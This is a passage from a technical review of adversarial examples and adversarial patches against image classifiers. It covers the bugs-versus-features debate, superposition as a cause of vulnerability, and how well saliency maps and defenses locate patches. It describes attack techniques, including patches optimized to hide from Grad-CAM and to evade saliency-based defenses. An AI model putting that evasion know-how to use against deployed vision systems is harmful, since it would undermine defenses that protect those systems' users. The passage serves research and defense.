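| Standard, total length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, total length up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

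New networks also learned nothing useful from these perturbations. Nakkiran repeated the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using their fixed rule for choosing the wrong class. A new network trained on standard perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly. A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly, and it gave 75.9% the wrong class that the rule assigned to the visible object, because it had learned from the objects and ignored the perturbations.

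Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it fit 99.9% of the training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. To memorize the wrong labels, the network had to produce opposite predictions for nearly identical images, so its output had to change steeply over tiny distances.

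In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that useful, non-robust features are partly responsible for the weakness, so that fixing bugs won't eliminate attacks. They also saw the failed learning test as support for their view, because the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer. This is expected if transfer and learning both depend on shared features.

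Some errors are therefore specific to one network, but researchers needed a special search to isolate them. Brown and colleagues did not penalize transfer when they optimized their patches, so their method is closer to the standard attack, which fooled a new network more than half the time.

### How often ordinary attacks use network-specific errors

Crawford and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary attack depends on such errors. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged the four sets of output probabilities into $\bar f$. They then compared this average for the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$:

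$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of clean images, one from the original class and one from the target class. If $JS_\Delta$ is near 1, the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs as much as a real change of class would. If it is near 0, their outputs hardly change, and Crawford and colleagues call the image an adversarial bug.

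The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.1, for ResNet-50s trained with three methods. The second method, sharpness-aware minimization, trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
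| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

Weak attacks rely heavily on errors specific to the attacked network, while strong attacks mostly change features that other networks also use. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting such an error often takes a smaller change than altering a feature. When the attack is allowed a change large enough for both, the gradient points more toward altering features, probably because features shaped the network's loss throughout training.

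The sharpness-aware networks support the idea that these are separate weaknesses. They had far fewer bugs than ordinary networks, but the perturbation needed to change their features was no larger. It averaged about 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 in adversarially trained networks.

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the errors survive small changes to the picture. They made perturbations of up to 16/255 with the standard attack and with Nakkiran's, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and color shifts used in training. The standard images kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of Nakkiran's returned to the correct class. A feature that helps on ordinary photographs should survive such changes, because the network was trained to ignore them.

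The measure also helps explain why ordinary training on the robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues can produce a network that is easy to attack. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network had 2.0% accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network adversarially trained on the original images. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the first network had a value below 0.1 on this measure, too few for adversarial bugs to explain the gap. The network apparently used non-robust features, even though its training images were meant to exclude them.

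These conclusions all assume that transfer is a sign of real features. The four comparison networks had the same design and training data as the attacked one, so an error that all ResNet-50s share would count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. Shared errors should be taken seriously because superposition can produce them systematically.

### How overlapping features interfere

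A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If the network stores three features there, at least two of them must overlap. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength in a given image. The layer holds the sum $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$, and the network reads feature $j$ by projecting this sum onto $\mathbf{v}_j$:

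$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The second term is interference, the false reading that other features cause.

In an invented example, the directions are (1, 0) for "toaster", (0.6, 0.8) for "stripes" and (0.6, −0.8) for "grass". An image with only stripes, at strength 1, gives a toaster reading of 0.6. The network can suppress this by subtracting 0.7 from the reading and treating anything below zero as zero. A real toaster feature of strength 1 still gives a reading of 0.3. But an image with both stripes and grass at strength 1 produces the sum (1.2, 0), and the toaster reading after subtraction is 0.5, which is higher than the reading from the real toaster feature. Later layers can't correct the mistake, because a toaster feature of strength 1.2 would produce the same sum.

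This arrangement works well if stripes and grass rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. It introduced the small models that most of this research uses and reported early evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial attacks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that the interference is at most $k\mu$ if at most $k$ features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$. An attacker can exceed the usual interference by activating more features at once or by making them stronger.

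Small perturbations can raise the toaster reading by changing many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap the toaster direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds 1 point to the reading. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that perturbations look like noise because they combine features whose only connection is that the network stores them in overlapping directions. The attacker can exploit these overlaps at every layer, so the errors can build up.

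### From a toy model to ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a model that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ serves the same purpose as the subtraction in the toaster example. They trained 30 such models, varying how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. They measured vulnerability as the extra reconstruction error from a perturbation one-tenth as long as the average input. Models trained with rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable.

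Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Two opposite directions interfere only negatively, and ReLU removes negative readings, so the amount of superposition doesn't determine vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways, but they argue that such effects should have worked against the trend they found.

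They also reversed the experiment by training models adversarially, which made them less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

For ResNet-18, the evidence is indirect because no one knows all of its features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that had undergone different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features chosen from a long learned list. The more robust the ImageNet network, the more accurately the autoencoders could rebuild its activity with a given number of features. Gorton and Lewis conclude that robust networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another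 reason for the result. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap less.

Their count of active features tests the proposed mechanism more directly. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated an average of 126 features. Images altered by a repeated-step attack activated 351, though a weaker one-step attack barely changed the number. The interference explanation predicts this increase, but an altered image might also activate more features for other reasons, such as falling outside the range of ordinary photographs.

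Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. To measure superposition, they used sparse autoencoders and calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the activity is spread over them. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled this number. With ten classes, it could cut the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose to as much as four times the original in the deep layers.

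Bereska and colleagues attribute the difference to spare capacity. A large network with an easy task can add features that help it resist attacks, while a small network with a hard task has to drop some. That might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten. But it contradicts the simple claim that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition. A network could also store more features and still become more robust if it arranged them so that their overlaps did less harm, as in the opposite pairs.

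### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues made a more specific prediction. If attacks exploit interference, the directions of the features should reveal which changes an attacker will make. They tested this on an artificial task in which every input number counts as evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compressed the input $\mathbf{x}$ into $\mathbf{h} = W_e\mathbf{x}$, with fewer dimensions than there were classes, and computed logits from $\mathbf{h}$. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$ with a change $\boldsymbol\delta$ of limited length, the best direction is

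$$\boldsymbol\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)$$

Evidence for a third class will therefore change too if that class's direction overlaps with $\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s$. The researchers compared this prediction with the perturbations that a gradient attack found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

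These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, so a gradient attack should find roughly that direction with or without superposition. The experiments that changed the overlap provide better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. (An attack counted only if the largest total still belonged to the original class.) With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

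Overlapping features also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. If the data contain strong patterns of co-occurrence, different networks end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting weights. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they occurred in pairs and 98% when a single pattern linked all the classes. Two networks that differ only by a rotation of their internal directions have identical overlaps, so the same perturbation works best on both.

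The same researchers then trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each attack, they calculated how much the perturbation changed the logits of classes other than the original and the target, and how much change the overlaps predicted. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under perturbations of up to 2/255.

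| Dimensions before the logits | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the overlap falls, as the theory predicts, but part of this effect comes from the setup, because ten logits computed from two numbers can change together in only a few ways. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

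The last column is harder to explain if superposition is the main cause. Giving every class its own dimension stopped all attacks in the artificial task, but in the vision transformers it left accuracy under attack almost as low as before. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the weakness isn't just a result of reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did change with the width of the layer. But the figures also show that an attack can succeed without overlap between class directions in the last layer. The cause could still be overlap in earlier layers, which the researchers did not control, or something else.

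Superposition is thus enough to make a controlled model vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues say they have not shown that it is necessary. No one has yet varied superposition directly throughout an ordinary trained classifier to see whether robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis say they don't know of a way to do this, and Bereska and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Where a bug ends and a feature begins

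In the toaster example, stripes and grass are real features that the network uses correctly in other pictures. Its only error is detecting a toaster, which happens because of how it stores the three features. The attack therefore uses real features to cause an error in the model. Other networks may make the same error, because the training data influence which features overlap.

This complicates the tests that are supposed to separate bugs from features. If the same features overlap in two networks, a perturbation that exploits the interference will transfer between them, and Crawford and colleagues' measure will count it as a change in real features. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference can also explain the wrong-label experiment, because the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If so, neither transfer nor learning from wrong labels can rule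 out a flaw in how networks store features.

Overlap between features also affects what "non-robust" means. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to everything relevant to the decision, and non-robust in a network where it overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features without reference to how a network stores them. Nakkiran objects that their definition is too loose to describe the data, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary images.

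*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two theories in a toy model like that of Gorton and Lewis. Of its 100 features, 30 were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. However, the set-up almost guarantees this result. With 10% of the features active, a typical input has a length of nearly 10, so the attacker could make changes of length about 1, five times the largest value of a weak feature. The model also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so the weak features are "non-robust" only by analogy.

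### What this would mean for patches

Errors specific to one network probably explain little of a universal patch's effect on unfamiliar networks. Brown and colleagues varied the background, position, size and angle during optimization, and most of Nakkiran's perturbations stopped working after similar changes. Crawford and colleagues found a trend from bugs in weak attacks to features in strong ones, which also suggests this, although they did not test patches.

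Such errors could still help a patch fool the network it was designed to attack. Nakkiran's attack didn't include rotations or crops in its optimization, and an attacker who includes them may find blind spots that survive them. The patches of Pintor and colleagues also had little success on some unfamiliar networks, so part of their effect may be specific to particular networks. Patches that fail when moved by one pixel are more likely to rely on such errors than universal patches are.

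Researchers could easily adapt Crawford and colleagues' measure by optimizing a patch on one ResNet-50 and testing it on others that differ only in their random starting weights. They would need a plain square of the same size as a control, since covering part of an object also changes a network's output.

Superposition could help a patch in the same way as it helps a small perturbation, but a patch has more direct options. Suppose the patch can change the features at its location by a total length of 10. Putting all of that into the toaster feature raises the toaster reading by 10. If 50 other features each overlap the toaster direction by 0.1, the best mixture raises the reading by 12.2, with a third of the increase coming from interference. With 1,000 such features, the best mixture raises it by 33.2, with 91% coming from interference. Superposition could be a minor addition or the main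 cause, depending on how many features overlap and how easily pixels can activate them. Either way, it would help explain why an optimized patch works better than a photograph of a toaster, which contains no such mixture.

A patch could also succeed without any superposition. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, an attacker could always change the answer by adding enough evidence for another class, but they didn't count this as an attack because the correct answer changed too. A patch on a table beside a banana can also change a network's answer by adding strong toaster features, but for a person the correct answer is still "banana".

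Sparse autoencoders could help distinguish the two explanations. If feature reliance is the main cause, a toaster patch should activate a few toaster features very strongly. If interference is the main cause, the patch should activate many features, including some that rarely occur with toasters, and reducing their overlap with the toaster direction should weaken the patch. The natural comparison would be a toaster photograph the same size as the patch.

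No one appears to have published such a test on image classifiers. The nearest experiment, *Detect and Suppress*, applied sparse autoencoders to robot-control models. The researchers switched a patch on and off while a simulated robot worked and found a feature that tracked the patch's presence. They reduced this feature whenever a detector signaled an attack. With the patch appearing ten times per run, one model's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. In the other three settings, the gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance with 500 runs each.

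When no patch was present, suppressing the feature all the time cut the same model's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%. The patch had evidently activated something connected with the model's normal work, as both feature reliance and superposition predict. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it did not measure how the feature overlaps with others and the patch had no target class.

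## Do saliency maps show the classifier relying on the patch?

A saliency map is meant to show which regions of an image led to the classifier's answer. If a patch works because it outweighs everything else in the picture, the map should highlight the patch. Researchers who tested this got conflicting results, with some maps highlighting mainly the patch and others barely highlighting it.

Patches are a good test of saliency maps because the cause of the error is known. If a network classifies a photograph correctly but labels it "toaster" after someone adds a patch, the patch caused the change. A map that doesn't highlight the patch is either wrong or measuring something other than the cause.

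### What the maps measure

A gradient map shows how much the logit of a class $c$ would change if each pixel changed slightly:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the pixels, so it does not necessarily show how much a region contributes to the score. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

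Grad-CAM works on a grid of feature vectors inside the network. With $A_i^k$ for the $k$-th number in the vector of cell $i$, and $N$ cells in the grid, it computes

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad G_i^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_i^k\Big)$$

and stretches the result to the size of the image. In a network that averages its last grid and then applies one linear layer, such as ResNet-50, $\alpha_k^c$ is the class's weight for feature $k$ divided by $N$. Grad-CAM on that grid then gives the positive part of what each cell adds to the logit. If a patch produces long feature vectors at its own location, as Yu and colleagues measured, and those vectors point toward "toaster", a Grad-CAM map for "toaster" has to highlight the patch. The weak point is the step from cells to pixels. Grad-CAM treats a cell as a description of the pixels beneath it,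 although the cell may depend on nearly the whole image.

Occlusion covers a small part of the image with a box, records how much the class's score drops, and repeats this across the image. It comes closest to testing causes because it removes part of the image and measures the effect. But the result depends on the size of the box. A box of 11 by 11 pixels hides only 3% of a 64 by 64 patch, and if the other 97% is enough to keep the classifier's answer at "toaster", the score may barely move.

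### Repairing a patched image

The best-known evidence against the salience explanation comes from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg's *LaVAN* (2018). They attacked Inception-v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image. Starting from a misclassified image, they repeatedly changed all the pixels slightly along the gradient toward the original class until the original label returned. They then mapped the total absolute change at each pixel. In a second version, they followed the gradient away from the target class instead.

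Correcting the label on a picture of a whale that the network had classified as "baseball" took many changes inside the patch, but also many outside it, which accented the whale's body. For a sports car labeled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the correction strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings and left the patch almost untouched. Moving the image away from "iPod" hardly changed the patch either.

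Karmon and colleagues put 28 universal patches in the bottom right corner of 100 test images. Half of the patches used valid pixel values, and the rest used values beyond the normal range. In each repair map, they found the 42-by-42 window with the most activity, measured by either the largest single change or the total change. That window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 0.7% of cases in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, which used valid pixel values and total change, the rates were 5.2% and 5.4%.

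Karmon and colleagues concluded that the patch is not particularly salient to the network, contrary to what Brown and colleagues had proposed. They expected that if it were, the changes needed to correct the classification would be concentrated in the patch.

But the part of an image that is easiest to change to correct an error may not be the part that caused it. Suppose the toaster's logit exceeds the banana's by $p - 2b$, where $p$ is the strength of the pattern in the patch and $b$ is the strength of the banana. Without a patch, $p = 0$ and $b = 3$, so the difference is −6 and the classifier outputs "banana". Adding a patch with $p = 10$ raises the difference to 4, and the output becomes "toaster". The gradient is 1 for $p$ and −2 for $b$, so the repair changes $b$ twice as fast as $p$. The logits become equal when $p$ falls to 9.2 and $b$ rises to 4.6. The repair map therefore shows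 twice as much change on the banana as on the patch, although the patch alone caused the error.

The position of the patches is another problem. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so most of the reported figures are below chance. Repairs seem to be less common in corners in general, perhaps because photographs usually show their subject near the middle and pixels at the edge have fewer paths to the output. Repair maps for unpatched images would show how active that corner is without a patch.

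Optimization could also make the gradients inside a patch small. The attacker keeps changing the patch in the direction that raises the target's score, and the gradient shrinks near a maximum. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Karmon and colleagues stopped optimizing each universal patch once the target's probability had stayed at 90% or more for 30 steps in a row, which doesn't guarantee that the score had reached a maximum.

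The repairs restored the label by strengthening the whale or the car alone, so the network was still using the evidence for the original object. This fits the averaging argument, in which the patch outweighs that evidence but does not remove it.

A masking test gave the opposite result for the same kind of patch. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, estimated how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Most of the pixels with high values lay inside the patch, both for patches made by Brown's method and for a LaVAN patch that made an Inception network classify images as "baseball". Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of nearly 80% of the patched images. A detector based on such changes caught 98.1% of attacks with a toaster patch, 99.7% with a banana patch and 99.2% with the baseball patch.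 The toaster and banana patches were probably easier to find because they had a size of 25%, far more than the 2% in the repair experiment. Still, masking pixels tests their effect on the output more directly than finding where a small change would help most.

### Patches designed to stay off the map

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used patches to test Grad-CAM. They optimized a patch to produce the target class and also to keep the Grad-CAM map for that class low at the patch's location. With $\hat{G}^t$ for the map scaled to sum to one, the loss was

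$$L = -\log P(t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_i$$

Each patch was made for a single image, covered 8.2% of it, and sat in a top corner, usually away from the main object. The table compares these patches with ordinary ones. "Share of map" is the percentage of the Grad-CAM map's total weight that fell on the patch, which would be 8.2% if the map were uniform. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to produce more accurate Grad-CAM maps.

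| Network | Ordinary patch: success | Share of map | Hidden patch: success | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.3% | 37.9% | 94.7% | 3.2% |

The ordinary patches behaved as the salience explanation predicts. On the three standard networks, the patch covered a twelfth of the image but accounted for between 62% and 76% of the map's total saliency. But hiding the patch from the map reduced the attack's success only a little, and on GAIN it didn't reduce it at all.

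Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the true cause of a prediction. The ResNet-34 result suggests why. That network averages its last grid, so if the map came from that grid, as is usual, it correctly showed which cells supplied the evidence for the target. Most of that evidence must then have been in cells outside the patch, and the patch must have produced it, since nothing else in the image had changed. Attackers can apparently spread a patch's effect beyond its location when they have a reason to.

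The hidden patches were also partly hidden from occlusion, a test that removes pixels, although no one had optimized them for that. On GAIN, an ordinary patch accounted for 80.4% of the occlusion map and a hidden patch for 31.6%. That was still nearly four times the hidden patch's share of the image, so occlusion was harder to fool than Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM can also miss a patch that no one tried to hide. Subramanya and colleagues made ordinary universal patches against GAIN for 20 target classes. For 17 of them, the patch accounted for at least 47% of the map. However, the "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6% of images while accounting for 0.0% of the map, and the "plant" patch succeeded on 98.7% while accounting for 1.1%.

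In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to make a patch that people would not notice. Their attack chooses a textured region that matters to the correct class, starts from the pixels already there, and penalizes visible changes. The result is between an ordinary patch and a small perturbation. It is confined to a square of 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, and the penalty keeps the changes subtle even though the change per pixel has no fixed limit. In a test, 28 people correctly picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time.

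Dutta and Zhang checked whether the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the patch. It fell outside in 70% of cases on average, from 54% for ResNet-50 to 81% for the transformer Swin Base. They present this as a counterexample to Brown and colleagues' claim that patches are inherently salient.

The figure is less striking than it sounds, because a point chosen at random would fall outside the patch 86% of the time. The peak was inside the patch about twice as often as expected by chance, and more than three times as often for ResNet-50. This comparison is rough, since the attack is designed to put the patch where Grad-CAM was already high for the correct class. The peak's location also reveals little about the rest of the map, because a patch could hold a third of the total weight without containing the peak.

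One of these attacks was designed to make the patch inconspicuous on Grad-CAM maps, and the other to make it inconspicuous to human viewers. They show that a patch can succeed without standing out on a saliency map, but they are poor evidence about patches optimized only for the target class.

### Defenses that look for salient regions

Several defenses depend on ordinary patches being salient, so their detection rates are indirect evidence on the question. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, describe one for universal patches:

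1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for the class that the network reports.
2. Average the map over windows of 51 by 51 pixels, find the highest point, and draw a box around it covering about a fifth of the image.
3. Paste the contents of the box into the least salient part of two other images.
4. Report an attack if the network gives both of these images the same class as the original.

Chen and colleagues tested universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image on four datasets. Jujutsu detected 96% of the successful attacks on average and raised a false alarm on 3.3% of clean images. It could rarely have detected an attack unless the box contained most of the patch, so the gradient maps must usually have highlighted the patch.

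Like the repair maps of Karmon and colleagues, these are gradient maps, but they found the patch and the repair maps did not. The averaging in step 2 explains a little of the difference. Without averaging, detection of patches covering 10% of the image fell from 98.4% to 91.9%, because single pixels on ordinary objects sometimes had the highest values. But adding up the changes over a window helped Karmon and colleagues only slightly. Their patches were smaller and always in a corner, they attacked a different network, and they did not average over noisy copies of the image. Any of these differences could matter, and neither experiment varied them one at a time.

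*SpaNN*, which relies on clusters of strong activations, reports a detection accuracy of at least 96.64% on image classification, however many patches the image contains. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, SentiNet, an older defense, detected only 73% of attacks. SentiNet computes saliency maps for several classes and discards the regions they share, on the assumption that an attack affects only one class. Chen and colleagues explain its failures by noting that the patch can lie in these shared regions. Such a patch is salient for several classes at once, as it would be if it lowered some logits while raising the target's.

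Clean photographs also have salient regions, so finding one is not enough to identify an attack. Chen and colleagues criticize the masking test of Jha and colleagues for this reason. Masking the most important part of a real object can also change its label, so the test flags many clean images. The third and fourth steps of Jujutsu are meant to distinguish a patch from an ordinary object.

Dutta and Zhang tested their attack against Jujutsu and against digital watermarking, a defense that removes pixels with high values on a saliency map. The table shows how often ResNet-50 still predicted the target class after the defense processed the image.

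| Attack | Jujutsu | Digital watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's method | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| LaVAN | 0.3% | 54.0% |
| IAP | 99.8% | 89.8% |

Jujutsu's failure against IAP is weak evidence about salience, because a patch made for one photograph may stop working when Jujutsu pastes it into another. Jujutsu can then judge the image clean even if the saliency map highlighted the patch. Digital watermarking doesn't paste the patch into another photograph, so its failure is better evidence that IAP patches don't stand out. The LaVAN patches are an intermediate case. More than half of them survived a defense that removes salient pixels, which gives some support to Karmon and colleagues' view that these patches are less salient than Brown's.

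Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Jujutsu and adds a penalty for high values on the gradient map inside the patch. The success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. They argue that an attacker can't reduce the patch's influence on the map without also reducing its influence on the answer. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden patches, some of which were also universal, contradict this as a general rule. SmoothGrad may be harder to fool than Grad-CAM. Computing time also limited the attacker in this test. Computing the map at every step is so slow that Chen and colleagues used only 200 training images and five noisy copies per map, and one patch still took about 18 days.

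### How well do the maps find a known trigger?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods on networks with a fault they had planted. They retrained a ResNet-50 and a VGG19 on ImageNet after pasting small pictures into a few of the training images and changing those images' labels. One network learned to label images containing a smiley emoji as "bullfrog". The four pasted-picture triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test images.

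For 100 images with a trigger, the researchers computed the correlation between each saliency map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Ten of the methods use gradients, and six change parts of the input and observe the effect. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks. The plain gradient map and four of the other methods that change the input did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

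Matching a mask of the whole trigger is a stricter test than locating a patch for a defense. A map that highlights only the eyes of the emoji correlates poorly with a mask covering the whole square, even though it locates the cause and the network may use only the eyes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) similarly objects that earlier benchmarks did not rigorously establish which pixels a correct map should highlight. A planted trigger also differs from an adversarial patch because the network learned the trigger from labeled examples, while an attacker searches for a patch that fools a network no one has tampered with.

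Even so, the result weakens any argument that relies on a map that doesn't highlight the patch. Most of these methods did poorly at outlining a region that was certainly responsible for the answer, even though no one had designed that region to evade them. Occlusion's success is also consistent with the results on GAIN, where it gave the hidden patches far more weight than Grad-CAM did. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can miss things too, including very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

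### Where a patch does the most damage

Another way to study salience is to move the patch around and record when it works. Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, did this on a large scale with a dataset called PatchMap. They took two of the patches made by Pintor and colleagues, "plate" and "electric guitar", and pasted them into 2,000 ImageNet photographs at every second pixel position, in three sizes. This required about 150 million runs of ResNet-50. (An earlier preprint describes the test as covering ten patches and 50,000 images, but that would have taken about 19 billion runs. The researchers tried all ten patches on only 50 images.)

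Any wrong answer counted as a success. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified photographs for which at least one position caused an error.

| Patch size | Share of the image | "Plate" | "Electric guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 pixels | 5% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 by 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The large "plate" patch fooled ResNet-50 on 84% of photographs at the best of 12,544 positions, which is a generous standard, but on only 39% at a random position. A patch that outweighed everything else in any picture would work almost anywhere. For these patches, the outcome therefore depends heavily on what they cover and what they leave visible.

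The most damaging positions were mostly on the object, often on a distinctive part such as a dog's head. Kimhi and colleagues used this to place patches without using the attacked network, by running a separate segmentation network to find the object and putting the patch where that network's confidence was highest. For the large "plate" patch, this raised the success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points over random placement on six networks, including CLIP and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The gain is modest because much of the object is not especially vulnerable and the method often misses the best position.

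A patch on the object can both add its own pattern and hide evidence for the correct class. PatchMap can't separate these effects because it has no plain squares for comparison. Hiding evidence probably accounts for much of the damage at the smallest size, since a pattern designed for 50 by 50 pixels loses most of its detail when shrunk to 10 by 10. The patches are also less effective against ResNet-50 because Pintor and colleagues optimized them on other networks. Karmon and colleagues optimized their universal patches on the network they attacked, and those patches worked at most positions, at least when their pixel values could exceed the normal range.

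### Influence is not the same as sensitivity

Brown and colleagues' claim is correct if salience means influence on the answer. The patch is the only thing that changed, masking a few of its pixels often restores the original label or produces a different one, and occlusion attributes most of the influence to it. PatchMap adds that how much influence a patch needs depends on how much evidence for the real object remains in view.

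The Grad-CAM results on three standard networks and the long feature vectors both indicate that, for ordinary patches, the evidence for the target class tends to be located at the patch. But hidden patches still made the classifier predict the target class on 78% to 95% of images, even though they accounted for no more of the Grad-CAM map than their area would predict. An explanation that depends on a few extreme cells therefore describes the usual attack but not every possible one.

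Gradient maps find many universal patches well enough for a defense to work, but the repair maps of Karmon and colleagues rarely peaked at the patch. The evidence therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that the answer is always most sensitive to the patch. A patch that has raised the toaster's score far above the banana's can be hard to weaken with small changes because it contributes so much.

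## What targeted attacks reveal about the content of a patch

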